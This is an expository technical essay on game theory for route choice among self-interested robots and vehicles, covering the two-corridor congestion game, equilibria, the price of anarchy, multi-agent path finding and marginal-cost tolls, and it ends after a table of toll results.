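# Incentives that keep self-interested robots from colliding: route choice as a game

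## Route choice as a game: the basic ideas

Robots, driverless cars and other autonomous machines often share space with machines that belong to someone else. Each plans a path to its own goal, usually the shortest one, and when two paths meet at the same moment, the machines crash or block each other. Route choice is therefore a game in the mathematical sense, because the result of each machine's choice depends on what the others choose. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, can be used to predict which paths self-interested machines will take. It also helps a designer, such as a warehouse operator or a traffic authority, work out which charges or rewards would change those choices.

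An agent is a robot, vehicle or program that chooses its own path and considers only its own cost. A path is a route from start to goal, and a link is the stretch of a path between two neighbouring points. Cost is a number that represents whatever the agent's owner wants less of, such as travel time, battery use, spending or repairs. A strategy is a rule for choosing a path, such as "always take the shortest" or "toss a coin". Two agents collide when they occupy the same place, or cross the same link, at the same time.

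### Two robots and two corridors

Robots A and B leave the same room at the same moment for the same loading dock, which they can reach by either of two corridors. The short corridor has a cost of 2 and the long one has a cost of 3. If both robots enter the same corridor, they collide, which adds 5 to each robot's cost. Neither robot knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The table gives the four outcomes, with A's cost first in each cell.

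| | B takes the short corridor | B takes the long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the short corridor** | 7, 7 (total 14) | 2, 3 (total 5) |
| **A takes the long corridor** | 3, 2 (total 5) | 8, 8 (total 16) |

This is a very small congestion game, the name for games in which a link costs more as more agents use it.

If each robot planned as if it were alone on the map, both would take the short corridor and each would incur a cost of 7. To predict what they do when each takes the other into account, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can lower its own cost by changing its choice alone. The outcome with A in the short corridor and B in the long one is an equilibrium, because switching alone would raise A's cost from 2 to 8 or B's from 3 to 7. The reverse, with B in the short corridor and A in the long one, is an equilibrium for the same reason.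 The other two outcomes are not equilibria, because either robot could lower its cost by switching corridors, from 7 to 3 if they collide in the short one and from 8 to 2 if they collide in the long one.

Both equilibria are pure, meaning that each robot picks a single path. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to whole trajectories of cars with speeds and steering angles. The trajectories are in equilibrium if no car can do better by switching to another feasible trajectory while the others keep to theirs.

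### When the robots leave it to chance

A robot can also randomise. A mixed strategy gives each path a probability, and the robot draws its path accordingly. Suppose B takes the short corridor with probability p. A then expects to pay:

- in the short corridor, 2 + 5p
- in the long corridor, 3 + 5(1 − p), which is 8 − 5p

If one figure were lower than the other, A would do best to take that corridor every time. A therefore randomizes only if the two are equal, so 2 + 5p = 8 − 5p, and p = 0.6. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium each robot takes the short corridor with probability 0.6.

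The robots meet in the short corridor with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and in the long one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they collide with probability 0.52. Putting p = 0.6 into either formula gives each robot an expected cost of 5. If they had coordinated, one would have had a cost of 2 and the other 3, so even the robot that took the long corridor would have done much better. A robot that chooses by tossing a fair coin also has an expected cost of 5, even if the other robot is trying to collide with it, so the mixed equilibrium is no better for it than the coin toss.

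John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) gives part of the reason to take such a poor outcome seriously as a prediction. It proves that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, provided that mixed strategies count. The proof defines a rule under which each player shifts probability towards any choice that would do better than its current mix. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it leaves some combination of strategies unchanged, and at that combination no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The rule also keeps symmetric combinations symmetric, so a game between identical players always has an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. In the corridors, both pure equilibria require the robots to behave differently, so the mixed equilibrium is the only one available to two identical robots that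 run the same program and have nothing to tell them apart.

### Total cost and the price of anarchy

The total cost of an outcome is the sum of the agents' costs. In the corridors, the lowest possible total is 5, which both pure equilibria reach. The mixed equilibrium has an expected total of 10. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, here 10/5 = 2. Counting only pure equilibria would give 1 and suggest that selfishness does no harm, so readers need to know which equilibria a reported price of anarchy covers to interpret it.

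Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed this ratio as a measure of how much a network loses when nobody coordinates its users. They called it the coordination ratio; the later journal version, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), *Worst-case equilibria*, calls it the price of anarchy, the name now in common use. Their simplest case closely resembles the corridors. Two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two equal links, and each picks a link by a fair coin. Half the time they pick the same link, which then carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The expected load on the busiest link, which is the quantity they measure, is therefore 3/2, compared with 1 if the agents split up. They proved that with two equal links the ratio never exceeds 3/2, however many agents there are. In the two-agent case, the ratio is also 3/2 if we measure the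 sum of the agents' delays instead of the load on the busiest link.

The price of anarchy is meaningful only if the players reach an equilibrium, as Roughgarden (2015) notes in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. In the corridor example, two robots that both enter the short corridor are not in equilibrium, and their total of 14 is 2.8 times the minimum, which exceeds the price of anarchy of 2.

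### Two causes of collision

Self-interested agents can collide for two quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

One cause of collisions is that the robots do not bear the cost of them. Suppose the building's owner bears the full cost of 5 per robot, in damage and in staff time to separate them. Each robot's own cost is then 2 in the short corridor and 3 in the long one, whatever the other does, so both take the short corridor and collide every time. This is the only equilibrium, and better reasoning by the robots would not change it. Economists use the term externality for a cost that falls on others rather than on the party whose choice caused it.

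An externality can do harm even when the robots bear part of the burden. Suppose that sharing a corridor only slows the robots down, adding 0.8 to each one's cost instead of 5. A robot that joins another in the short corridor has a cost of 2.8, compared with 3 on the other route. It saves 0.2 for itself but adds 0.8 to the other robot's cost. Both robots therefore take the short corridor, for a total cost of 5.6, although the total would be 5 if they split up.

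*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) gives an example in which collisions do not affect the robots' rewards. Two robots move about a small grid, and each earns an average reward of 1/2 for as long as the game runs, whether or not their routes keep putting them in the same cell at the same moment. Routes with endless collisions are therefore Nash equilibria, just as routes with none are. The paper proposes adding rewards to certain paths until only the good equilibria remain.

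Robots that plan without accounting for each other do not always crash; they can also deadlock. In simulations in *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025), robots that treated every other robot as a static obstacle deadlocked and never all got through (a 0% success rate). These robots did try to avoid contact, so this is not purely a case of ignored cost. But their planning did not account for the other robots also choosing where to go.

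The other cause is failed coordination, as in the original two-corridor game. A collision there has a high cost for both robots, and each pure equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost. But there are two such equilibria, and each robot does better in the one where the other takes the long way round. If each robot plays its part in the equilibrium that suits it, both enter the short corridor and incur a cost of 7. Nash noted that combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another need not give an equilibrium. In one of his examples, two players gain 1 each if their choices match and lose 10 each if they do not, so combining the two equilibria in this way gives the worst result in the game.

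Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, further divide coordination failures into those that happen by chance and those that are certain. In their example, two robots start in the same zone between two charging bays, each with room for one. Robots with different programs may choose the same bay by chance, but robots with the same deterministic program always will, because they reason identically from the same starting point. The paper links this to reports of driverless cars from a single company deadlocked at narrow intersections and in parking lots. This explanation is plausible, but the reports are not a controlled test of it. Randomising can help, but two robots that choose once, independently and with the same probabilities, still collide at least half the time.

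Engle and colleagues tested in simulation what happens when cars follow different equilibria of the same traffic game. When each car followed its planned trajectory without updating it, most of the tested cases ended in a collision. Since real cars can react to one another, the researchers also let every car observe the others and recompute its plan at each step, but still found collisions in almost all scenarios. The test was harsh because each car kept selecting the equilibrium that was best for itself, and the cars sometimes avoided collisions when the geometry was easy and they had plenty of distance. Still, the results suggest that frequent replanning does not replace agreement on who yields.

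Two agents can reach agreement if one commits early enough for the other to see its choice. In a hardware experiment in *MultiNash-PF* (2024), a person and a small wheeled robot swapped places. The encounter has two equilibria, one in which both yield to their right and one in which both yield to their left. The robot computed both in advance, then compared the person's movement with each to identify which one the person had chosen. This works when one party leads and the other adapts. Two robots that both wait for a lead, or both try to give one, still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

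### Why nobody simply assigns the paths

A central planner would remove both causes by sending A down the short corridor and B down the long one, for a total cost of 5. Computing such assignments for many robots is called multi-agent path finding, which means planning paths on a graph so that no two agents are in the same place at the same time. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) points out that work in this field usually assumes central control or full cooperation. That assumption is reasonable inside one company's warehouse, where a planner is probably the better tool.

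Gautier, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiated Path Planning for Non-Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, describe a superstore that hires contractors because it lacks the technology to build its own robots. One company's robot roams the aisles checking stock, and another company's robots clean the floor. Each contractor is responsible to the store only for its own task, and may pay a penalty or lose the contract if the task is not finished. The stock-checker gains nothing by waiting for a cleaner to pass. The store owns the aisles, but it does not operate the robots and cannot dictate their every move. Gautier and colleagues also think it unwise to rely on the sensors that stop a robot from hitting a shopper, because using them to keep robots apart can cause long delays and even collisions.

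Even if the contractors agreed to obey a planner, it would need to know what each path costs each robot, and only the contractors know that. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) notes that self-interested agents will misreport their costs when they benefit from doing so. In the corridor example, a planner might assign the long corridor to whichever robot reports the smaller extra cost for taking it. The true extra cost is 1 for both robots. If one contractor reports 4 instead, its robot gets the short corridor, and the other contractor soon learns to report 5.

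On public roads, the owners are direct competitors. 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes a video from Austin, Texas, in which robotaxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla met in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward, the Tesla backed up and came forward again, and none of them got through. The three companies' systems had no way to negotiate which car should go first.

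### What a toll can change

A designer who cannot command the agents may still be able to change their costs. A toll is an amount added to an agent's cost for using a path, link or place, and a subsidy is an amount taken off. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (2021) treats both as payments between the designer and the agents, with amounts that depend on the paths the agents choose. The agents remain free to choose, and the designer relies on them to respond to the changed costs out of self-interest.

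Tolls deal most directly with ignored cost. In the version where the building's owner bears the damage, a flat toll of 2 on the short corridor would only move the collisions to the long one, because both robots would then face a cost of 3 for the long corridor and 4 for the short. The charge has to depend on the collision. If the owner bills each robot 5 whenever the two share a corridor, the robots face exactly the costs in the table, and colliding every time is no longer an equilibrium. Coordination can still fail, however, because the charge doesn't determine which robot should give way.

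Charging both robots the same toll does not settle that either. With a toll of 1 on the short corridor, the two corridors cost the same before any collision, and both pure equilibria remain. In the mixed equilibrium, each robot now chooses either corridor with equal probability, which lowers the collision probability from 0.52 to 0.50, the lowest any equal toll can achieve.

An unequal toll can leave only one equilibrium. If the designer charges only B a toll of 7 for using the short corridor, that corridor costs B 9 when A stays out of it and 14 when A is there. The long corridor costs B 8 and 3 in the same two cases, so B takes it whatever A does, and A's best reply is to take the short one. This equilibrium has no collision and the lowest total cost, and B never pays the toll. A subsidy of 7 to B for using the long corridor would steer the robots just as well, but the designer would have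 to pay it on every trip. The designer can also start from the desired outcome and work back to the charges that produce it for larger groups, such as the four rovers in a later section. This method requires the designer to know the robots' costs and have a reason to charge B rather than A.

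## How a collision enters the model

In the two-corridor game, a collision occurs whenever both robots choose the same corridor, and it adds 5 to each robot's cost. Other models forbid collisions, count only head-on meetings, or use the probability that two robots are in the same place. How a model treats collisions affects which outcomes are equilibria and sometimes whether a meeting counts as a problem.

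### Congestion as a cost that rises with use

Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every game in a certain class has at least one pure equilibrium. When these games are applied to routes, a finite number of agents each choose a path, and an agent's cost is the sum of the costs of the links on its path. Each link's cost depends only on how many agents use it, not on which agents they are or when they use it. The two-corridor game fits this description. The short corridor costs a robot 2 if it is alone and 7 if both robots choose it, and the long corridor costs 3 alone and 8 shared.

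The standard proof uses a potential, a single number attached to each outcome. For each link, add its cost with one user, its cost with two users, and so on up to the current number of users. Then add the results for all links. If n agents use link e, and c(k) is what each user pays when there are k of them, the link contributes

c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n).

When an agent leaves the link, this sum loses its last term, c(n), which was the agent's cost there. When an agent joins a link, the sum gains the newcomer's cost. So when an agent changes path, the potential changes by exactly as much as the agent's own cost.

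The table gives the total cost and the potential for the original corridor game and for the milder version, in which sharing a corridor adds only 0.8 to each robot's cost.

| Outcome | Sharing adds 5: total cost | Sharing adds 5: potential | Sharing adds 0.8: total cost | Sharing adds 0.8: potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the short corridor | 14 | 9 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| One in each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
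| Both in the long corridor | 16 | 11 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

In the original game, suppose both robots start in the short corridor. If one switches, its cost falls from 7 to 3, and the potential falls by the same 4, from 9 to 5. Neither robot can then gain by moving. In any congestion game, every selfish switch lowers the potential, so the agents can never return to an earlier arrangement. Because there are only finitely many arrangements, the switching must eventually stop, and it can only stop at a pure equilibrium.

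Selfish switching reliably lowers the potential, but it can raise the total cost, which is what the designer cares about. In the milder game, a robot that leaves the long corridor to join the other robot lowers the potential from 5 to 4.8 but raises the total cost. Marginal-cost tolls, the subject of the next section, align the potential with the total cost, so that selfish switching lowers both.

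The argument also assumes that agents switch one at a time. If two robots in the short corridor recompute their paths at the same moment, they both move to the long corridor, find it just as crowded, and move back. They can repeat this forever.

Rosenthal's game is atomic, meaning that each agent is large enough to change the cost of a link by itself. A nonatomic game, as *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022) explains, has infinitely many agents, each with a negligible effect. The corresponding equilibrium is the Wardrop equilibrium, in which all traffic takes the lowest-cost paths at the current loads, so every path in use has the same cost.

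Suppose a continuous stream of small carts replaces the two robots, and a share x of the stream takes the short corridor. Let the cost of the short corridor be 2 + 5x and that of the long one 3 + 5(1 − x). The two costs both equal 5 at x = 0.6. The same equation gave the mixed equilibrium for two robots, but 0.6 is now a share of the traffic rather than a probability. The outcome is no longer random, and the model no longer represents encounters between individual carts.

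The nonatomic version also has only one equilibrium, whereas the two-robot game has three. This is typical of nonatomic models, and *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (2025) notes that the value of an equilibrium in them is often unique. The model therefore leaves out failed coordination, one of the two causes of collision. That is probably a fair simplification for thousands of cars on a motorway, but it removes much of the problem for four robots at a doorway.

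### Collision as a forbidden event

In multi-agent path finding, a collision has no price. A plan that contains one is invalid. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, set out the usual rules. The map is a graph of places joined by links, time advances in steps, and in each step an agent either waits or moves to a neighbouring place. They list five ways in which two or more plans can conflict:

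- Vertex conflict: two agents are in the same place at the same step.
- Edge conflict: two agents travel along the same link in the same direction at the same step.
- Swapping conflict: two neighbouring agents exchange places in a single step, which means that they meet head-on.
- Following conflict: an agent enters a place that another agent is only just leaving.
- Cycle conflict: several agents in a ring all move into the next one's place at once.

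Researchers disagree about which of these conflicts to forbid. Stern and colleagues know of no work that allows vertex conflicts. Most search-based planners also forbid swapping but let one agent follow directly behind another, while some other methods forbid following too. If robots may not follow directly, a column moving down an aisle needs an empty place between each robot and the next, so only half as many robots get through in the same time.

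Conflict-based search is a common way to find a valid plan. *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two agents on a small grid. The planner first gives each agent its shortest path, and in this example both paths lead to the same cell at step 2. The planner then creates two versions of the problem, one that bars the first agent from that cell at step 2 and one that bars the second. In each version, it replans the restricted agent's path and leaves the other unchanged. It then continues searching from the version with the lower total.

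As a result, delays are unequal. Suppose five robots reach a doorway at the same step and only one can pass at a time. One goes straight through and the others wait 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, for a total of 10. A congestion game could reproduce that total by assigning each robot the average delay of 2 steps, but it would predict different behaviour if there were also a wide detour that adds 2 steps. If every robot faces the average delay, none of them gains by leaving the doorway, so all five may stay. If the robots know their places in the queue, the last two will take the detour and the first has no reason to. A designer who sets tolls from the averaged model would therefore misjudge which robots will respond to them.

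Delays also spread to robots that don't need the doorway, because a waiting robot takes up space and may block the aisle behind it. Robots that have finished can be obstacles too. Stern and colleagues note that most work assumes agents stay at their goals, where they block anyone who needs to pass through, although some newer work lets them disappear on arrival. In a congestion game, by contrast, a crowded link affects only the agents that use it.

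In the models so far, a planner chooses all the paths, so there is no game yet. Wang and colleagues, whose survey draws on more than 200 papers, list path finding for agents with partly conflicting aims as a direction for future research. Routing theorists do let each agent choose its own path, and they add a rule about who goes first. In *Routing Games over Time with FIFO policy* (2017), agents join a first-in, first-out queue at each link, and the link's capacity determines how many can leave per step. According to the paper, such games often have no guaranteed pure equilibrium once they include time, and even one agent's best reply to the others can be hard to compute.

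The model also needs a rule for who goes first when agents arrive together. *Nash equilibria in routing games with edge priorities* (2018) gives agents priority according to the link they arrive by. If all agents share one start and one goal, a pure equilibrium always exists, but even in the best one some agents may travel in circles. An equilibrium is also certain in some other games with timing. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* proves this for two agents that can meet at certain places to speed each other up. In general, though, Rosenthal's guarantee depends on ignoring when agents use a link, and it can fail once the model includes the queue.

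### A cost for crossing paths, without exact timing

A timed plan is only useful if the agents can keep to it. *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (Hanaka, Melissinos and Ono, 2026) considers delivery robots and vehicles that have a route but no exact timetable. Nobody can know in advance whether two of them will meet, so the model penalizes the possibility. On each two-way link, an agent's penalty is the link's weight multiplied by the number of agents that use the link in the opposite direction. Agents going the same way add nothing to the penalty.

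With this small change to the cost, selfish switching always reduces the total amount of crossing, counting each pair of agents once. Rosenthal's game does not guarantee this for total cost. If an agent switches to a path with three fewer crossings, on links of weight 1, the total also falls by three. The total is therefore a potential, so a pure equilibrium always exists, and the arrangement with the fewest crossings is one. This means that the price of stability, the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, is 1.

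The worst equilibrium can still be far worse than the best outcome. Hanaka and colleagues give an example with a triangle of two-way links and two agents at each corner, one bound for each of the other two corners. If all six take the direct link, each meets one agent coming the other way and has a cost of 1, for a total of 6. An agent that went the long way round would meet two others instead of one, so nobody switches. But if all six travelled clockwise, nobody would meet anyone and the total would be 0, which makes the price of anarchy unbounded.

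That result depends partly on leaving distance out of the cost, so that a longer route adds nothing to it. If each link travelled also added 1, the direct arrangement would have a total cost of 12 and the clockwise one a total of 9, because three of the six agents would have to cover two links. The direct arrangement would still be an equilibrium, but its total would be only a third higher. Agents can therefore still fail to coordinate, but "unbounded" overstates the problem for robots whose costs include distance.

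Hanaka and colleagues also ask how hard these outcomes are to compute. Checking whether an arrangement is an equilibrium is easy. It takes one shortest-path calculation per agent, with each link weighted according to the oncoming traffic. Finding an equilibrium by repeated switching is also fast if the link weights are fairly small. With very large weights, each switch may bring only a slight improvement, so the process can take extremely long. The general problem is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of searching step by step for a solution that no single step can improve. The same is true of Rosenthal's game on networks, except in special cases, such as when all agents share a start and goal.

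Deciding whether the agents can avoid crossings altogether is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In a warehouse, this means deciding whether the operator could make every two-way aisle one-way and still let every robot reach its goal.

The table compares the three models for two robots that use the same narrow aisle.

| | Congestion game | Multi-agent path finding | Crossing costs |
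|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, same moment | Both pay more | One waits a step | No extra cost |
| Opposite directions, same moment | Both pay more | One waits for the aisle to clear, or goes round | Both pay more |
| Opposite directions, an hour apart | Both pay more | No delay | Both pay more |

Both robots in the two-corridor game travel from the same room to the same dock, so with crossing costs they would have no conflict, even if they collided on entering the corridor.

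### Congestion when movement is uncertain

Robots slip, stop for obstacles and wait for packages that arrive at random. In *Congestion-aware path coordination game with Markov decision process dynamics*, Li, Calderone and Açıkmeşe (2022) allow for this by modelling each robot as a Markov decision process, in which each possible next state has a known probability given the current state and action. For example, a robot that tries to move one cell ahead usually gets there but sometimes ends up in another neighbouring cell. A robot's plan determines the probability that it will be in a given cell and take a given action at each time step.

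Congestion in a cell is the sum of these probabilities over all robots, weighted by each robot's "impact factor". A robot pays a charge that rises with congestion, plus a separate cost that represents its task. The impact factor also multiplies the congestion charge. In the paper's example, a sedan has a factor of 1 and a trailer has a factor of 2, so the trailer adds twice as much to congestion and is twice as sensitive to it. The potential requires this symmetry, so the model cannot represent a heavy robot that adds a lot to congestion but is insensitive to it.

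The game has exactly one equilibrium if congestion charges never fall as congestion rises and each robot's own cost for an action rises strictly with its probability of taking that action. To find the equilibrium, each robot computes its best plan against the current probabilities, as if it were alone on a map with fixed costs. It then moves only part of the way from its old plan towards the new one, by a fraction that shrinks each round. These partial moves keep the robots from swinging back and forth together the way the two robots did when they both kept changing corridors.

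Robots can fail to coordinate even when their game has only one equilibrium. If the robots and their tasks are identical, both robots must use the same plan in that equilibrium, because otherwise swapping their plans would give a second one. In the two-corridor example, identical plans would again lead to frequent collisions.

Li and colleagues tested the method in a simulated warehouse of 5 rows and 10 columns, where three robots carried packages from pick-up chutes to drop-off chutes. The plans converged in about 20 rounds of computation. Over 100 trials, the robots' average times per package were close to the 16, 12 and 20 steps they would each have needed alone in the warehouse. The robots still collided, at an even rate throughout the run. The robot with the lowest impact factor (0.5) had the most collisions, and the one with the highest (1.5) had the fewest. The experiment shows that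 avoiding others added little time, but not how many collisions it prevented, because the paper gives no collision count for robots that ignored congestion.

Some collisions can be expected because the model measures congestion by adding the probabilities that each robot is in a cell. The total is 1 if one robot is certain to be there, and also 1 if two robots are each there with probability one half. Two independent robots would collide a quarter of the time in the second case, but the warehouse charge is the same in both when the impact factors are equal. The charge also depends only on which cell each robot occupies at a given step. Two neighbouring robots that swap cells never share one, so the model adds no charge for their meeting head-on.

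*Reducing Collision Risk in Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2022) applies a later version of the game to air traffic. This version bases the cost on the risk of collision, which is closer to what a designer wants to prevent. A player's costs depend on the other players' probabilities and not on its own, so a player is no longer penalized for congestion that consists only of itself. However, the earlier proof of a single equilibrium no longer applies, because it relied on costs that rise with a player's own probabilities.

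### Continuous motion

Real vehicles have speeds and steering angles and need room to brake, so they cannot jump from cell to cell. Engle and colleagues, whose cars collided when they followed different equilibria, compute those equilibria with two nested searches. They first build a graph of feasible movements for each car, in which each link lasts one second. The outer search extends the trajectories of all cars together, one second at a time, and rejects any extension in which cars collide. The inner search holds all but one car's trajectory fixed and looks for a trajectory that is better for the remaining car. If it finds one, the outer search drops the candidate set of trajectories and all its extensions. This discards no equilibria, because every opening stretch of an equilibrium is also an equilibrium under the same test.

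The inner search compares a car's trajectory only with others that reach the same end state in the same number of steps, so a car that could get there sooner by departing from the plan would still pass the test.

The model forbids collisions, as multi-agent path finding does, but it can also penalize each car for being close to others. Raising this penalty made the simulated cars more cautious. In a motorway merge, as Engle and colleagues raised the penalty and lowered the merging car's priority, the car went from cutting in aggressively to holding back and merging late.

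At a four-way intersection, the equilibrium condition alone does not determine which car goes first, so Engle and colleagues have the planner choose the equilibrium with the lowest weighted sum of the two cars' costs. If the first car's weight is at least half, it crosses before the other; otherwise it waits. They suggest that an outside arbitrator could assign right of way by setting these weights. But the weights only select an equilibrium. Engle and colleagues acknowledge that a car may prefer a different one, and they leave open how to give it an incentive to comply.

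Continuous motion also makes it easy to mistake a poor outcome for an equilibrium, because many planners improve a trajectory by small adjustments. For a car stuck behind a slower one, there may be no small adjustment that helps, even though overtaking would. Engle and colleagues call this a local equilibrium. In their narrow overtaking scene, a local method leaves the faster car behind, while their own search finds the way past.

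*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (Imran, Peters and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty by sorting routes into classes. Two routes belong to the same class if one can be bent smoothly into the other without passing through an obstacle, so passing another robot on the left and passing it on the right belong to different classes. The planner lists the classes available to each robot, scores combinations of them for length, smoothness and crowding, and keeps the best few. It then solves a game for each combination it kept. A robot's cost in this game covers only its effort and how far it strays from its reference route. Other robots enter the game through constraints that keep each robot on the chosen side, so the sum of the robots' costs can serve as the potential.

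Imran and colleagues ran 100 simulations with three robots and compared the results with a similar game that began from straight-line routes. The robots finished in 16.1 seconds on average instead of 17.7, and their average minimum separation rose from 2.06 to 2.53 metres. Their paths were about 3% longer, but a slightly longer route on the correct side was evidently better than a direct route through a crowd. In a trial with two real robots and a pedestrian who did not behave as the game predicted, the robots found another way round, whereas the software for the comparison method crashed. In the hardware trials, though, one central computer planned for the robots and a motion-capture system tracked everyone's position, so the trials tested the planning method more than the behaviour of separately owned robots.

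Both approaches need much more computing time as robots are added. On an open map, with goals at the same distance, the search by Engle and colleagues took 3.3 seconds for two robots and 396 seconds for three. Imran and colleagues needed about 0.04 seconds per planning step for three robots, 0.23 seconds for five and 1.27 seconds for six. Their simulated robots replanned every 0.1 seconds, so the method was already too slow for five robots.

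### What the models leave out

Robots rarely start at the same time. Rosenthal's game does not represent time, so two robots that use a link an hour apart count as sharing it. Timed models avoid this error but depend on robots keeping to schedule, since leaving even one step late can cause a collision. Stern and colleagues describe k-robust plans, which leave enough room for any robot to fall up to k steps behind. The extra room takes up space and time that other robots could have used.

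Standard path finding also assumes equal speeds, since every move takes one step. A loaded robot that needs two steps per link will reach a junction after the plan has given that junction to another robot. Some versions allow links with different travel times, or moves that depend on a robot's speed and the direction it faces. Engle and colleagues use graphs that include such details from the start, but precomputing the graph for their overtaking scene took several hours.

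In all of these models, the planner or the agents have a great deal of information. Li and colleagues assume that everyone's probabilities are fully observable, so a robot knows how likely every other robot is to be in every cell at every moment. Imran and colleagues assume that the positions and movements of all agents are known, and they treat the other agents as stationary while listing possible routes. Neither assumption fits well when competing companies share an aisle and keep their plans private.

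Finally, standard path finding assumes that each agent occupies exactly one place, but a wide robot may also block the places next to it, and a robot moving along one link may make a nearby link unsafe. *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2026) includes a version for trains, in which an agent occupies its current place and several of the places it has just left. In congestion games, if a large vehicle adds more to congestion than a small one, Rosenthal's proof no longer applies, and some networks have no pure equilibrium. The designer of a warehouse with both pallet carriers and small stock-checking robots therefore cannot assume that the robots will settle on fixed routes before any toll is applied.

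## Charging each agent for the delay it causes

A robot that joins a crowded link slows down everyone already on it, but it chooses its route based only on its own delay. The classical remedy is a marginal-cost toll, which charges each agent for the extra delay it causes the others. The British economist Arthur Pigou discussed the idea in 1920. When traffic is a continuous stream, the toll minimizes total delay. When there are only a few robots, they can still settle into a bad equilibrium, and in some networks the toll creates one that did not exist before.

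### Pigou's two roads

In Pigou's example, drivers can take either of two roads between the same towns. The wide road takes 1 unit of time, however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x units, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 0.3 units if 30% of them do. Since the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, selfish drivers all take it, which makes x = 1 and every trip 1 unit long.

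If a share x takes the narrow road, the average cost is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1.

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.75, so the price of anarchy is 1/0.75 = 4/3. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) cites earlier work showing that the price of anarchy for a stream of traffic never exceeds 4/3 if every link has an affine cost, meaning one of the form ax + b.

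To find the toll, consider a link that carries x units of traffic at a cost of c(x) per unit. The total cost on the link is x · c(x), and as traffic increases, this total grows at the rate

c(x) + x · c′(x).

A driver joining a link with traffic x spends c(x) crossing it and adds x · c′(x) to the others' total travel time, because c′(x) is the rate at which the link slows as traffic grows and x is the amount of traffic slowed. The toll equals this added delay, which is x on the narrow road and zero on the wide one. A driver on the narrow road therefore faces a travel time of x plus a toll of x, and traffic settles where 2x equals the wide road's travel time of 1. Half the drivers take each road, and the average travel time is 0.75.

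With the toll in place, drivers compare paths by how much their trip would add to the total cost. In equilibrium, a trip adds the same amount on every path in use and no less on any other path, so moving a little traffic between paths cannot reduce the total. With affine costs, the total is therefore at its minimum.

### The same toll for a few robots

When k robots share a link that costs each of them c(k), the total cost on the link is k · c(k). Without the last robot to arrive, it would be (k − 1) · c(k − 1). The difference is

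c(k) + (k − 1) · (c(k) − c(k − 1)).

The robot experiences the delay c(k) itself, so its toll covers only the delay it causes the other robots, which is the number of other robots multiplied by the added delay for each. All k robots pay the same toll, because removing any one of them would reduce the others' delay by the same amount.

Rosenthal's potential for a link adds up the cost to each user as the link fills. With the toll included, the k-th term of that sum is k · c(k) − (k − 1) · c(k − 1). The terms cancel to leave n · c(n), the total cost to the n robots on the link. Summed over all links, the potential now equals the total cost, so every selfish switch lowers the total. The arrangement with the lowest total cost is an equilibrium because no switch can lower it further.

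Under the marginal-cost toll, a choice of routes with the lowest total delay is an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria with more delay. Robots keep their routes if no robot can lower the total delay by switching alone, even if two could lower it by switching together. *On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games* calls taxes weakly optimal if at least one equilibrium has the lowest total delay, and strongly optimal if every equilibrium does. With a finite number of agents, the marginal-cost toll is always weakly optimal but may not be strongly optimal.

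In the milder version of the two-corridor game, sharing the short corridor adds only 0.8 to each robot's cost, so without a toll both robots take it. The marginal-cost toll is 0.8 for each robot when they share, which raises the cost of joining the other robot in the short corridor to 3.6, compared with 3 in the long one. Splitting up becomes an equilibrium, and the total cost falls from 5.6 to 5.

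The toll makes each robot account for the delay it causes, but it also creates a coordination problem, because each robot now prefers that the other take the long way round. There are two pure equilibria and a mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, each robot takes the short corridor with probability 0.8125, so the two still share a corridor about 70% of the time.

### When the toll is worse than none

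In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) calculated how bad an equilibrium can be under several kinds of toll. A local toll depends only on the cost of the link it applies to. A global toll can also depend on the rest of the network and on where each agent is going. A fixed toll stays the same however many agents use the link. The table gives the price of anarchy over all networks whose link costs are polynomials of a given degree, with any finite number of agents.

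| Toll | Affine costs | Up to quadratic | Up to cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 | 41.54 |
| Marginal-cost toll | 3.00 | 13.00 | 57.36 |
| Best fixed local toll | 2.15 | 5.33 | 18.36 |
| Best local toll | 2.01 | 5.10 | 15.55 |
| Global toll from earlier research | 2.00 | 5.00 | 15.00 |

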